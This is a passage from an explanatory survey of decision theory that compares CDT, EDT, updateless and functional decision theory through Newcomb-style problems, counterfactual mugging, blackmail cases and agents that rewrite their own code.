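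Near-perfect prediction is another matter. Neal argues that a predictor could achieve it only by simulating the participant's thoughts in detail. If such a simulation would be conscious, as functionalists about the mind believe, then a participant who is deliberating cannot tell whether she is the person or the simulation. If she is the simulation, her choice *causes* the predictor to fill the box or leave it empty. Suppose she gives probability *s* to being the simulation and cares only about how much money the real person gets. Taking one box gains $1,000,000 if she is simulated and forgoes $1,000 if she is not, so causal reasoning favours it when

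$$1{,}000{,}000\,s > 1{,}000\,(1-s)$$

which holds whenever *s* is more than about one in a thousand. Neal concludes that CDT gives the right answer throughout, two boxes from the realistic predictor and one from the simulator. He adds that if the predictor runs several unreliable simulations, a participant may do best to choose at random. The argument for one box depends on assumptions that a critic could reject. The simulation has to be conscious, or at least has to be something the participant could be, and it has to care about money that only the real person will ever spend.

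Sjölander's test imposes a theory on a whole population, and in his model of Newcomb's problem the result depends on how much the imposed theory changes the predictions. Let Δ be the probability that the predictor expects two-boxing when people follow CDT, minus that probability when they follow EDT. Imposing CDT gains each person the $1,000 and costs them Δ × $1,000,000 on average, so CDT does better only if Δ is below 0.001. If the predictor looks only at age, sex and education, changing people's decision theory doesn't affect its predictions, so Δ is zero and CDT wins. If it also reads eye movements or brain activity that a person's decision theory affects, EDT easily wins.

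Sjölander also proposes *personal decision theory*, which tells each agent to maximize her own utility instead of the average utility in her population. He proves that it is optimal when the decision theory affects people only through their acts, a condition that fails in Newcomb's problem whenever Δ is not zero. The proof also assumes that each agent's model of her own results is correct. In Newcomb's problem, a correct model would already include what is in the boxes, so the result offers little help to an agent who is uncertain about their contents.

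Both papers favour taking the extra thousand when the predictor only sorts people by category, and leaving it when the predictor simulates the participant. They disagree about cases in between, such as a predictor that scans brains without simulating them. If Δ is 0.5 in that case, a population of one-boxers ends up $499,000 per person better off than a population of two-boxers by Sjölander's measure. Neal would still tell each person in the room to take both boxes, because the predictor has already filled them. Neither has made an error that the other could point out, because Sjölander is evaluating a theory that people adopt before the scan, while Neal is evaluating a choice that they make after it.

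## Choosing policies instead of acts: updateless and functional decision theory (from 2009)

The best theory to adopt before a prediction does not always recommend the best choice to make after it. An agent could try to avoid this conflict by always acting in the way it would earlier have wanted to commit to. By the 1980s philosophers were defending versions of this idea, mostly with examples about promises and threats.

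### Parfit's hitchhiker and resolute choice

Derek Parfit gave the best-known example in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A man's car breaks down in the desert at night, and the only other driver for miles stops. The man has no cash, so he offers to pay for a lift once he gets home. He is a hopeless liar, so the driver can tell whether he will pay. Once he is home, paying gains him nothing. If he is the sort of person who would then keep his money, the driver sees this and leaves him in the desert.

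Suppose the rescue is worth $1,000,000 to him, the lift costs $1,000, and the driver reads people correctly 99% of the time. A man who would pay gets 0.99 × $999,000 = $989,010 on average, and a man who would not gets 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000. Even so, under CDT he should keep the money when he gets home, because paying cannot cause a rescue that has already happened. He should also keep it under EDT, because he can see that he is home, so keeping the money is no longer evidence that the driver left him behind.

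An agent who follows EDT wins the million in Newcomb's problem only because she can't see into the box. MacDermott and colleagues discuss a version with two transparent boxes, where the predictor puts the million in the large box if it predicts that the agent would take only that box on seeing the million. Followers of EDT and CDT take both boxes whatever they see, so they usually find the large box empty and average $11,000. An agent who leaves the thousand whenever she sees the million averages $990,010.

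Parfit concluded that it can be rational to turn oneself into someone who will later act irrationally. David Gauthier disagreed in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), arguing that if a disposition is rational, acting on it is rational too. He counted a disposition as rational if the agent can expect no other to bring her more utility. Edward McClennen, in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), defended *resolute* choice, in which an agent adopts the best plan and carries it out because it was the best plan, even if she later prefers to drop it. A *sophisticated* agent instead predicts which plans she would abandon and chooses among the rest. In the desert, she predicts that she won't pay, so she can't honestly offer to.

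One could reply that the man's only trouble is that he cannot bind himself, since CDT would tell him to sign an enforceable contract if he had one. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2004) defended standard decision theory in this way, arguing that it does not count against a rule if it leads to disaster only for agents who cannot bind themselves. In *Binding and Its Consequences* (2009), Meacham shows that this defence has surprising implications for other debates in decision theory and suggests rejecting it. His alternative tells an agent to act as she would initially have bound herself to act, even if she never had the chance.

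### Updateless decision theory

A similar theory came from the question of how to program an AI. Wei Dai's LessWrong post *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) treats the agent as a program that receives all its memories and sensory data as one input and returns an output. The world is a larger program that may run the agent's program in several places, such as the agent's body, a copy, or a predictor's simulation. The agent's response to an input affects what happens in all these places, so the agent should pick the response that makes the whole world-program run as it prefers.

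His first version chose the best output for each input separately. That can fail when copies need to act differently. Suppose that two copies receive the numbers 1 and 2, and that each earns $10 if they choose different doors. Neither number favours a particular door, but the plan "left on 1, right on 2" earns both copies the money. Wei Dai's revision of 2010 therefore has the agent choose a complete *policy*, which assigns an output to every possible input. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the value of a policy *f* as

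$$EU(f)=\sum_E M(f,E)\,U(E)$$

Here *E* ranges over possible histories of the world, *U*(*E*) is the utility of a history, and *M*(*f*, *E*) is the probability the agent gives that history, before observing anything, on the supposition that it follows *f*. The agent finds the policy with the highest value and returns the output that policy assigns to the input it receives. The theory is called *updateless* decision theory (UDT) because the agent uses its observations to look up this output but never to revise the probabilities in the formula.

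An agent like this may sound incapable of learning, but in ordinary problems it acts exactly as a learner would. Suppose that in each world *w* the agent makes an observation *o*, and that the payoff in *w* depends only on the policy's response to that observation. Then the value of a policy is

$$\sum_w P(w)\,U(w,f(o_w))=\sum_o P(o)\sum_w P(w\mid o)\,U(w,f(o))$$

The inner sum on the right is the expected utility of the act *f*(*o*) for an agent that has updated on *o*. Since the policy can assign a separate act to each observation, the agent maximizes the total by maximizing each inner sum, as an updating agent does. Wei Dai illustrates this with an urn that holds five red and five white balls. As someone draws the balls, an AI must state the probability that each will be red, and it earns more for accurate probabilities. The best policy is to state 1/2 for the first ball and, if that ball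 is red, 4/9 for the second, as an updating agent would.

The equation breaks down when the response to one observation affects the payoff in a world where the agent observes something else.

### Counterfactual mugging

Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) describes such a case. Omega, an honest being that predicts choices reliably, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives the agent $10,000 only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. The agent first hears of this when Omega announces that the coin landed tails and asks for the money.

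From a prior that gives each side of the coin a probability of one half, the policy of paying is worth

$$\tfrac12(-100)+\tfrac12(10{,}000)=\$4{,}950$$

and the policy of refusing is worth nothing. An updateless agent therefore pays. According to LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, CDT and EDT both recommend refusing. The agent knows that the coin landed tails, so paying neither causes a gain nor is evidence of one. Yet a follower of either theory would have accepted the deal if Omega had offered it before the toss. The forum's entry on *Updateless Decision Theory* calls this *dynamic inconsistency*: the agent's earlier and later judgments of the same act conflict.

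The mugging is a harder case than the hitchhiker. Most hitchhikers who would pay the driver get home, while most others are left in the desert. But everyone who pays Omega when asked loses $100 and gains nothing. Nesov also stipulates that the agent will never meet Omega again, and that if there are parallel worlds, the coin lands the same way in the overwhelming majority of them and the agent doesn't care about the rest. The only reason to pay is that paying was the better policy from a point of view the agent no longer has.

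Some people find the idea more natural in an everyday case. A reader of Nesov's post imagined a company selling $100 tickets for a $10,000 prize. When only two tickets remain, your neighbour buys one for you while you are out, and it loses. Many would repay him, since the ticket had an expected value of $5,000 when he bought it. But other readers pointed out that you have a lasting relationship with your neighbour, and that he might have given you the prize whether or not you would have repaid him for a losing ticket. Both points make repaying him easier to justify than paying Omega.

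### Timeless and functional decision theory

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, had meanwhile been working on *timeless decision theory* (TDT). A TDT agent treats its decision as the output of an abstract computation and considers what would follow from each possible output. If its twin runs the same computation, both will act the same way whatever the output is, so the agent cooperates. But the agent still updates on what it sees, and the LessWrong Wiki describes TDT's answer to the mugging as apparently undefined.

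Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *Functional Decision Theory* in 2017. An agent following functional decision theory (FDT) chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure wherever anything runs or predicts that procedure. It doesn't use its observations to rule out situations in which its choice might have mattered. It takes one box even when both boxes are transparent, cooperates with its twin, and pays the driver.

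MacDermott and colleagues separate these theories with a *mechanised causal graph*. An ordinary causal graph of Newcomb's problem has a node for the act, the prediction and the payoff, with arrows from causes to effects. A mechanised graph adds a node for the mechanism behind each variable, meaning the rule by which the variable responds to its causes. The mechanism behind the act is the agent's policy. One arrow runs from the policy to the act, and another runs from the policy to the mechanism behind the prediction, because what an accurate predictor predicts depends on the policy. Write *D* for the act, Π for the policy and *o* for what the agent has observed. The three theories then maximize

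$$\text{EDT: } \mathbb{E}[U\mid D=d,\,o]\qquad \text{CDT: } \mathbb{E}[U\mid do(D=d),\,o]\qquad \text{FDT: } \mathbb{E}[U\mid do(\Pi=\pi)]$$

An evidential agent treats its act as evidence about its policy, and so about the prediction. A causal agent supposes an intervention on its act, which cuts the causal link from its policy to the act, so the act carries no information about the prediction. An FDT agent supposes an intervention on the policy itself, so both the act and the prediction change.

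For the twin prisoner's dilemma, FDT also needs a different graph, because intervening on one agent's policy in a physical causal graph doesn't affect a copy in another room. In what MacDermott and colleagues call a *logical-causal* graph, the intervention changes what the shared source code computes, and so changes both twins. An agent's designer therefore has to decide two separate things: whether the agent updates on what it observes, and how it evaluates the supposition that it makes a given choice. The combinations yield six theories.

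| | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes | Twin prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | one box | both boxes | cooperate |
| CDT | both boxes | both boxes | defect |
| FDT with updating | one box | both boxes | cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | one box | one box | cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | one box | one box | defect |
| FDT | one box | one box | cooperate |

When the boxes in Newcomb's problem are transparent, an agent that updates on what it sees misses out on the million, whether it reasons causally or evidentially. But becoming updateless does not make a causal agent cooperate with its twin in the prisoner's dilemma, so choosing policies leaves part of the dispute between EDT and CDT in place. A causal version also has to specify when the agent forms its policy, because a policy formed after the prediction cannot have caused it. Barnett's thesis, *What decision theory provides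 the best procedure for identifying the best action*, discusses this at length and defends a policy-based form of CDT as a rival to FDT.

### Supposing the impossible

A program's output on a given input is a mathematical fact. If an agent's program cooperates, asking what would happen if it defected is like asking what would happen if 7 + 5 were 13. Such questions are called *logical counterfactuals*, and an agent using FDT must answer them to evaluate its options.

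In *On Functional Decision Theory*, which draws on his referee report for a philosophy journal, Schwarz argues that nobody has a good account of how to answer these questions. Mathematicians who reason from a false assumption accept everything that follows from it, and everything follows from a contradiction. If FDT agents reasoned this way, supposing that their theory recommended two boxes would lead them to conclude that the opaque box was empty, that it held a million, and that it held a round square. They could avoid this by keeping their confidence in ordinary arithmetic and refusing to draw such conclusions, but then their probabilities would no longer obey the usual laws. Joyce's theorem requires those laws to hold under supposition, so Schwarz doubts that Yudkowsky and Soares can adapt it to FDT as they claim.

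He also asks whether an agent that supposes FDT gives a different answer to one problem may assume that FDT's answers to other problems stay the same. If not, FDT will sometimes recommend an act because of the advantages of a different act in a different problem.

MacDermott and colleagues are more sympathetic to FDT but agree that it has a gap here. A causal agent could in principle learn what it needs from experiments on similar agents, but nobody can yet say, even in principle, how an FDT agent would learn what follows from a logical intervention.

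Updateless choice may not need logical counterfactuals. Schwarz suggests supposing "I am the kind of agent who chooses A", which is an ordinary proposition that could be true. Updateless EDT needs only the probability of each outcome given each policy, and MacDermott and colleagues think it is probably an adequate substitute for FDT. They say the two seem to disagree only on problems that philosophers think may not be well defined, such as the smoking lesion. This is a good reason not to reject updateless choice just because FDT lacks a theory of logical counterfactuals.

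### Do these theories earn more?

Yudkowsky and Soares claim that FDT performs at least as well as CDT and EDT in every fair dilemma, and often better. They call a dilemma fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on what the agent does, or would do, in that dilemma. If an ideal agent is the kind that best achieves its goals, this claim would settle which decision theory it has.

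Schwarz objects that FDT gives absurd advice. Suppose a blackmailer will ruin you unless you pay $1, and you are certain that you'll never be in such a situation again. The blackmailer predicts people's reactions very reliably, but not perfectly. FDT tells you to refuse and accept ruin, because people who would refuse seldom receive the threat. Schwarz replies that you have already received it, so you can no longer avoid it. He admits that he can't prove this from premises his opponents share.

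William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) gives a more extreme case. You must take one of two boxes, the left for free or the right for $100. A predictor that errs once in a trillion trillion cases has put a bomb in the left box if and only if it predicted that you would take the right one. You can see the bomb, and the predictor has left a note saying it expected you to take the right box. According to FDT, you should take the left box and burn to death. As a policy, taking the left box kills you once in 10²⁴ cases, while taking the right box costs $100 every time, so taking the left box is better unless you value your life at more than $10²⁶. MacAskill objects that you now know exactly what each box would do to you, and that a rational agent who knows this takes the better outcome.

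Defenders reply that hardly anyone who would take the left box ever sees the bomb, and nobody would if the predictor were infallible. One commenter on Schwarz's post argues that his counterexamples are impossible if the predictors are perfect, and that FDT agents still do better on average if the predictors are imperfect. Schwarz answers that he always meant the imperfect versions, and he agrees that FDT agents do better on average in cases like blackmail. But he denies that a population average is the right test, since one could instead compare how agents do across many decision problems, regardless of how each problem came about. By that measure selfish CDT agents usually win, because they make the most of whatever situation they are in.

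Another defence appeals to uncertainty about who is deciding. A predictor has to work out what you would do if you received the threat, so you might be the hypothetical person in its calculation, whose refusal prevents the blackmail. Schwarz says that he is sure he is real. He could be wrong if the predictor runs a conscious simulation, but then Neal's argument about simulations already gives a causal agent a reason to refuse. If the predictor uses some other method, the person reading the threat can be certain that she is not part of its calculation, so the defence seems to fail.

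Whether the possibility of being a simulation should affect an agent's choice also depends on what the agent wants. One objection in the discussion of *Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong* is that a selfish simulated agent has no reason to care about events outside the simulation. A defender of FDT says he is not selfish in this way, but concedes that the theory becomes "kind of incoherent" for agents that are. He says the same is true of every other decision rule.

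The claim needs qualification even by the test of average success. Schwarz describes a man who is sure that having children would make him miserable. The man thinks his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If following FDT meant not having children, the man would probably not exist, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all. So under FDT he should have children. But having them does nothing to secure his own existence, and a causal agent with the same father would have a better life.

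Wei Dai (2023), in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, raises a similar problem about prisoner's dilemmas. Imagine a population of mostly UDT agents and a few CDT agents, in which nobody can tell who is who and chance determines who plays whom. With the payoffs used earlier for the twins (1 each for mutual cooperation, 0 each for mutual defection, 2 for defecting against a cooperator and −1 for cooperating with a defector), let *k* be the fraction of CDT agents. If the UDT agents cooperate, each type earns on average

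$$\text{UDT: }(1-k)(1)+k(-1)=1-2k\qquad \text{CDT: }(1-k)(2)+k(0)=2-2k$$

If the UDT agents all defected, they would earn 0, so they do better to cooperate as long as *k* is below one half. But the CDT agents always earn exactly 1 more than they do. A defender of UDT can say that the UDT agents make these earnings possible, since a population of only CDT agents would earn nothing. That is a good reason for an agent to want others to follow UDT, but a poor reason to follow it itself if nobody can detect which theory it follows.

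Yudkowsky and Soares claim that FDT does best in fair dilemmas, which exclude cases where someone sets out to punish its followers. No theory could do best when its own followers are punished for following it. But causal decision theorists deny that Newcomb's problem is fair, because the outcome depends on the contents of a box that the agent no longer controls. Schwarz concludes that nobody has a neutral definition of fairness on which FDT always does best. He adds that an engineer could get some of the same benefits by changing what a CDT agent wants. An agent proud enough to prefer ruin to paying a blackmailer will refuse to pay, and if others know this, they will seldom threaten it.

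MacAskill objects more broadly that Yudkowsky and Soares mostly ask which procedure an agent should run, whereas philosophers propose CDT and EDT as standards for judging acts. Some defenders accept the distinction but say that a good standard should also endorse the procedure that does best. Their reply depends on the premise that higher average earnings are the test of rationality, which Lewis rejected. Someone who is building an agent and cares about its average results can reasonably accept that premise.

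### What the prior decides

Suppose, then, that an ideal agent does choose policies from its prior. Its prior still has a great deal to decide, and the mugging shows how much. Let *h* be the prior probability of heads. Paying is the better policy when

$$10{,}000\,h>100\,(1-h)$$

which means when *h* is greater than 1/101, or about 1%. *Another attempt to explain UDT* (2010) is explicit that the usual argument for paying assumes equal weights for the heads and tails worlds. An updateless agent that gives heads 50% pays, since the policy is worth $4,950 to it. One that gives heads 0.5% values the same policy at 0.005 × $10,000 − 0.995 × $100 = −$49.50, and refuses.

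Two updating agents with these priors would both become certain of tails once they saw the coin, and both would keep their money. The updateless agents still act differently from each other after seeing it, because neither uses the result to change the weight it gives to heads.

Some evidence could still lead them to agree. A policy can prescribe different responses to different observations, so if both agents had watched this coin land a thousand times before meeting Omega, their policies could take the earlier tosses into account. Each agent's choice depends on how much weight its prior gives to heads relative to tails, given everything the agent would have seen either way. If those weights still put the agents on opposite sides of the 1% threshold, learning that the coin landed tails won't resolve their disagreement, which is permanent. Both agents are coherent, want money, and follow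 UDT without error, and UDT doesn't determine which prior is correct.

The agent's prior also has to cover beings it never meets. A reader of Nesov's post invented "No-mega", which gives $10,000 to anyone who would *refuse* to pay Omega. Let *p* be the prior probability that the agent will meet No-mega and 1 − *p* the probability that it will meet Omega. A policy of paying is worth $4,950 × (1 − *p*) and one of refusing is worth $10,000 × *p*, so the agent should pay only if *p* is below about 33%.

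Other readers objected that No-mega is irrelevant once Omega has appeared and explained the rules. This objection, though natural, uses an observation to rule out No-mega. Suppose *p* is one half. An agent that updates on everything refuses because it knows the coin landed tails. An agent that updates on nothing also refuses because, under its prior, refusing has an expected value of $5,000 and paying only $2,475. Only an agent that updates on Omega's arrival but not on the coin pays. Many people who think the agent should obviously pay may have this partly updateless agent in mind.

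### How much to update

UDT therefore needs either a particular prior or a rule about which observations may change its prior. Martín Soto (2024), in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, agrees that UDT is exactly what an agent needs if it has a prior and simply wants to maximize its expected value. But he expects updateless agents to do worse on average in complex environments, for two reasons. First, an agent's early beliefs can lead it to fix a policy that later information can't correct, a problem he calls *trapped priors*. Second, updateless agents with different priors may fix policies that clash, especially if they race to commit first. Two days later he published *The lattice of partial updatelessness*, on agents that are updateless about some things and not others.

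Some readers replied that trapped priors result from faulty reasoning. They argued that a good prior would include the possibility that it is mistaken, and that the best policy from such a prior would let the agent keep learning. Soto answered that an agent has to stop working out its prior at some point, well before it has enough information to commit itself forever. His argument is persuasive for any agent we could build, but weaker for an idealized agent, which could consider every possibility it can describe. Even that agent would need to assign weights to those possibilities, though, and different weights can lead to different policies.

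*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* describes the debate over FDT as an impasse between people with opposed intuitions, and proposes treating the theory as an account of keeping commitments. This brings the discussion back to McClennen and Meacham. It also suggests that an agent that did commit itself at some moment could naturally start from the beliefs it had then, much as a causal agent that rewrites itself would. An agent that never made a commitment has to decide which of its earlier sets of beliefs to start from, and one that has just come into existence has no earlier beliefs.

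A related difficulty is that many people care more about themselves than about other people exactly like them. Someone about to be copied may care equally about both resulting people, but afterwards each of them may care only about himself. Wei Dai points out that such *indexical* values are not reflectively consistent, and that UDT avoids the problem only by assuming utilities over whole histories of the world, with no special place for "me". An ideal agent need not have utilities of that kind. But indexical values don't fully account for the difference between updateless and updating agents. Even an updating agent with no special concern for itself refuses to pay Omega, because it gives the heads world a probability of zero.

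Unlimited computing power makes it harder to choose a starting point. Suppose Omega uses a distant digit of π instead of a coin, so that an even digit leads to the reward and an odd digit to the request for $100. An agent that hasn't calculated the digit may give each case 50%, which makes a policy of paying worth $4,950 on average. If the digit is odd, an ideal agent that knew all of mathematics from the start would give an even digit zero probability and refuse to pay. It would pay only if it were *logically updateless*, meaning that it chose its policy from the standpoint of an agent that hadn't yet done the calculation. It's unclear how much mathematics that less informed agent should know. If it knew almost none, it could hardly work out the consequences of its policies, but if it knew too much, it would have no reason to pay.

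In his 2023 post, Wei Dai counts this among several open problems. He thinks the Machine Intelligence Research Institute may have made a mistake by presenting FDT as a clear advance, and he is no longer sure that UDT is on the right track. A contributor to the discussion of *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* cites Soto's 2023 draft report, which describes an apparent metaphysical obstacle to making an agent logically updateless. The contributor adds that Soto seemed interested in finding a way to examine an impossible world, such as one in which the digit is even, that would stay stable however much computing power the agent applied to it.

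## What an agent that can rewrite itself becomes (from 2010)

An agent that can edit its own code can treat the choice of a decision theory as one more decision and install whichever theory would serve its goals best, even if philosophers haven't agreed on one.

### The case for convergence

Suppose a very capable agent notices that it keeps losing utility because of its decision theory. Since it wants utility and can change its code, it replaces the theory with a better one, and repeats this until no further change would help. If every capable agent does the same, their starting theories hardly matter. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, consider this argument as an objection to their own research, since it would let programmers leave decision theory to the machine. They cite Skyrms for the underlying point that choosing a decision procedure is itself a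 decision problem.

In one of their examples, someone is about to copy a CDT agent and have it play a prisoner's dilemma against the copy. Mutual cooperation gives each player 2 and mutual defection gives each 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. If the agent keeps its theory, both players defect and each gets 1. If it rewrites itself before it is copied so that it will cooperate with its copy, the copy inherits the change and each gets 2. The rewrite *causes* the copy to cooperate, so an agent that cares only about the effects of its acts has a good reason to stop following CDT.

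Arbital's *Reflective stability*, an entry in an online reference work, gives the usual definition of the term. An agent is reflectively stable in some respect if, when it can build a successor or modify its own code, it will only produce a successor that thinks similarly in that respect. Reflective *consistency* is weaker. An agent that accepts any plan good enough to reach a set level of utility would approve a successor of its own kind, but it might also approve one that maximizes utility, because it expects the maximizer to reach that level too. Goals tend to be stable. For example, an agent that wants only paperclips will build successors that want only paperclips. As this example suggests, stability is no sign that a way of thinking is good or correct.

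### Choosing a successor for Newcomb's problem

So CDT is unstable, but whether agents converge depends on what they become. Suppose three agents want only money, and one follows CDT, one EDT and one UDT. Each may replace itself with any program. The replacement will then face Newcomb's problem, with a predictor that correctly predicts the replacement's choice 99% of the time.

Suppose the predictor will read the replacement's code before it fills the boxes. A one-boxing replacement earns $990,000 on average and a two-boxing one earns $11,000. All three agents calculate the same figures, because the choice of code both causes the prediction and is evidence about it. Schwarz calls it uncontroversial that anyone who can commit to one-boxing before the prediction should do so. He adds that such a commitment turns the later self into an automaton that carries out a plan without deciding anything.

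Now suppose the predictor read the *original* agent's code last week, worked out what it would turn itself into, and filled the boxes accordingly, and the agent hasn't looked inside. A CDT agent reasons that no rewrite can change what is in the boxes, so a two-boxing replacement is worth $1,000 more than a one-boxing one, and it builds the two-boxer. For an EDT agent, building a one-boxer is strong evidence that the boxes contain the larger prize, so the figures are the same as before. A UDT agent chooses a policy from its prior and gets the same figures as the EDT agent.

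Finally, suppose the boxes are transparent and the agent saw the million before it could rewrite itself. The EDT agent already knows the million is there, so its choice gives it no further evidence about the money, and it builds a two-boxer, as the CDT agent does. The UDT agent still judges policies from its prior, so it builds a one-boxer, and it would leave the thousand itself for the same reason.

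| When the predictor gets its information | CDT's successor | EDT's successor | UDT's successor |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the rewrite | one box | one box | one box |
| Before the rewrite, contents still hidden | both boxes | one box | one box |
| Before the rewrite, contents already seen | both boxes | both boxes | one box |

Self-rewriting therefore leads the three agents to make the same choices only when the predictor's information comes from after the rewrite. Otherwise each successor keeps some of the reasoning of the agent that built it.

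A causal decision theorist that could rewrite itself would become what theorists call *Son-of-CDT*. As Soares and Fallenstein describe it, an agent following CDT at time *t* rewrites itself to act, from then on, in whatever way a causal calculation made at *t* would have favoured. If it does this at noon, its successor takes one box from a predictor that scans it at one o'clock, and both boxes from a predictor that scanned the original at eleven. Two causal agents with the same goals can therefore end up with different rules merely because one rewrote itself an hour earlier.

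EDT's successor also depends on the time of the rewrite, but through what the original agent had observed by noon rather than what had already happened. It takes one box from the eleven o'clock predictor as long as the original agent hadn't looked inside.

Soares and Fallenstein give the agent that faces its copy two chances to rewrite itself, one before the copying and one after. Before the copying, CDT favours becoming a cooperator. If the agent misses that chance, the copy is a separate player that will cooperate with some probability *p*. Cooperating is then worth 2*p* and defecting 2*p* + 1, so the agent leaves its code alone and defects. Its preferences are the same on both occasions. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that "maximize expected utility" does not pick out a best act without a method for working out what would happen if the agent acted differently. They call the preferences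 and the method together an *optimization target*, and say that CDT's target drifts over time. In this example, the earlier agent would give up as much as 1 unit of utility to stop the drift.

EDT is unstable too. In another of their cases, an AI that trades shares believes there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher, who can predict the AI perfectly, finds out whether the scandal is real. She sends a message asking for $100 million only if there is no scandal and the AI would pay, or if there is a scandal and the AI would refuse, and the message explains this rule. An EDT agent that receives it pays, because paying means that there is no scandal, and losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million. But an agent that would pay loses 0.996 × 100 + 0.004 × 150 = $100.2 million on average, whereas one that would refuse loses only 0.004 × 150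 = $0.6 million. An EDT agent that foresaw this would therefore rewrite itself to refuse before any message arrived.

### Blackmail with a stolen copy of the code

Soares and Fallenstein's *retro blackmail* problem shows that CDT leads to some losses that an agent cannot avoid by rewriting itself, no matter how early in its life it does so.

A researcher has a virus that would do $150 million of damage to a wealthy AI and the same to herself. It can be deactivated only if the AI pays her $100 million, and she will release it only if she is confident that the AI would pay. If she were going to read the AI's code tomorrow, a CDT agent would rewrite itself today to refuse, and she would see this and not release the virus. But in retro blackmail, she already has a copy of the AI's original code. The AI knows this and can still rewrite itself before she decides. She can't see whether it does,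 but she can predict this from the original code.

A CDT agent treats her prediction as fixed. In millions of dollars, its options look like this:

| | She predicts refusal, so no virus | She predicts payment, so she releases it |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite itself to refuse | 0 | −150 |
| Leave its code alone | 0 | −100 |

Leaving the code alone is at least as good in both columns, so the agent doesn't rewrite itself. The researcher works this out, releases the virus and collects her $100 million. If the agent is sure that she predicts payment, it would pay almost $50 million to stop someone else from installing the change.

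Rewriting itself on its first day would not have seemed worthwhile to the agent either. Nothing it does once it is running can change what its original code was, or causally affect a prediction based on that code. Choosing whole policies isn't enough, because a causal agent that chooses a policy after it comes into existence still treats the prediction as independent of its choice. Soares and Fallenstein want a theory on which the agent reasons that the calculation based on its old code will match the result of its own deliberation. If the agent rewrites itself, the researcher will have predicted that, and the agent loses nothing.

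A defender of CDT can reply, as Lewis did about Newcomb's boxes, that the agent is merely unlucky. Someone who would release a virus because of the agent's old code has put the agent in a bad position, and it does the best it can. As a judgment of the act, this reply is consistent with CDT. But it does not save the claim that self-modification leads every agent to the same decision theory, since an agent that started with UDT would never be in this position.

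### Several stable theories

If one theory were the only stable one, agents that kept rewriting themselves could only stop there. UDT has a good claim to stability. Let *f*\* be the policy with the highest value according to the agent's prior. Any replacement the agent installs will follow some policy *g*, and

$$EU(g)\le EU(f^*)$$

because *f*\* is already the best available. The agent has nothing to gain by changing, as long as the world responds only to what it does or would do. The condition matters. If someone rewarded agents for having source code in alphabetical order, an agent following any theory would have reason to rearrange its code.

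In *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar but more guarded claim, that FDT is reflectively stable in fair problems as far as they know. They test this on Fiona, an FDT agent who has received a blackmail letter demanding $1,000. Fiona doesn't want to switch to CDT for long enough to pay, because she reasons that an algorithm that arranged to pay would be a tempting target and she would receive more such letters.

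But Son-of-CDT is stable as well. It already does whatever is best by the standard fixed at noon, so no later change could look like an improvement to it. It would even preserve its refusal to protect itself against retro blackmail. The successor that an EDT agent builds is also stable. UDT has no single stable version either, because two updateless agents with different priors will each keep their own prior. Self-modification therefore has many possible end points, depending partly on an agent's starting theory, its prior and when it rewrites itself.

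### Rewriting before doing the calculation

Self-modification does help somewhat with the problem of logical updatelessness. In the mugging that depends on a distant digit of π, suppose the agent has a small computer today but will have a large one tomorrow. Today it can't calculate the digit, but it can write the program that it will run tomorrow. A program that pays if the digit is odd looks worthwhile by today's estimate, so the agent writes it. Tomorrow the agent calculates that the digit is odd and pays, even though it knows that paying gains it nothing.

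The program that runs tomorrow acts as an updateless version of today's agent would. For an agent whose computing power grows, being updateless about a calculation is much the same as being the product of an earlier rewrite. This suggests that the less informed agent should choose its policy knowing whatever mathematics it has worked out by the time it rewrites itself.

The answer doesn't specify which decision theory the agent uses to choose its new program, and a causal agent and an evidential one may choose differently. Timing is also a problem, because an agent that rewrites itself after very little thought risks the trapped priors that Soto describes, while one that waits too long will already have learned the facts that make it unwilling to pay. An ideal agent that knows every digit of π from the start has no period of ignorance in which to make the commitment.

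### What should a builder start with?

Some researchers who accept that CDT is unstable still think it is the right theory to build into an AI. They argue that if a program affects the world only through the actions it outputs, it can't do better than to choose those actions for their effects. If it also affects the world in other ways, for instance because others read it, the best program depends on the details of the situation. A capable causal agent will study those details and install the best program itself, so nobody else needs to design this successor to CDT, known as Son-of-CDT. Anyone who trusts the agent with its other decisions should trust it with this one too.

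This defence works for correlations that arise after the rewrite, but not for those that come from the original code. In retro blackmail, the builder chooses the original code, and so causes what the researcher will read in it. A builder whose machine refuses to pay loses nothing, while one who installs plain CDT and waits for it to improve itself loses $100 million. So even a causal decision theorist should not start with plain CDT if someone may use the original code in this way. The defence allows for this exception, since it applies only when the choice of program has effects only through the program's actions, but the exception is a large one for software that other people can copy.

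Another objection concerns correlations that existed before anyone wrote the agent's code. If the universe is very large, it may contain many distant agents that reason as this one does. Neither a causal agent nor any successor it builds will ever cooperate because of what its choice implies about theirs. A defender of CDT can say that the agent loses nothing by this, since the distant agents' choices follow from their own programs and no act here can change what a program outputs. Opponents answer that they don't propose to change any mathematical fact. In a deterministic world, a person who steps back from a cliff doesn't change a fixed future either, but it still makes sense for her to ask what would happen if she walked on. The disagreement is again about what an agent should suppose when it weighs an act, and self-modification doesn't resolve it. There is a separate dispute about whether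 other agents would also demand more when bargaining with a causal agent's successor.

According to a related argument, the choice between theories hardly matters to engineers, because they would build the same AI whichever theory they followed. An engineer who follows CDT has causal reasons to build a machine that takes one box in Newcomb's problem, and followers of EDT and UDT would also program it to take one box.

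But a builder is in the same position as the original agents in the table, and the agreement has the same limit. It covers only predictors that will examine the finished machine. If a predictor has already studied the *builders* and filled the boxes on that basis, the causal builder programs a two-boxer and the evidential builder programs a one-boxer. If the builders can also see that the million is there, only the updateless builder still programs a one-boxer.

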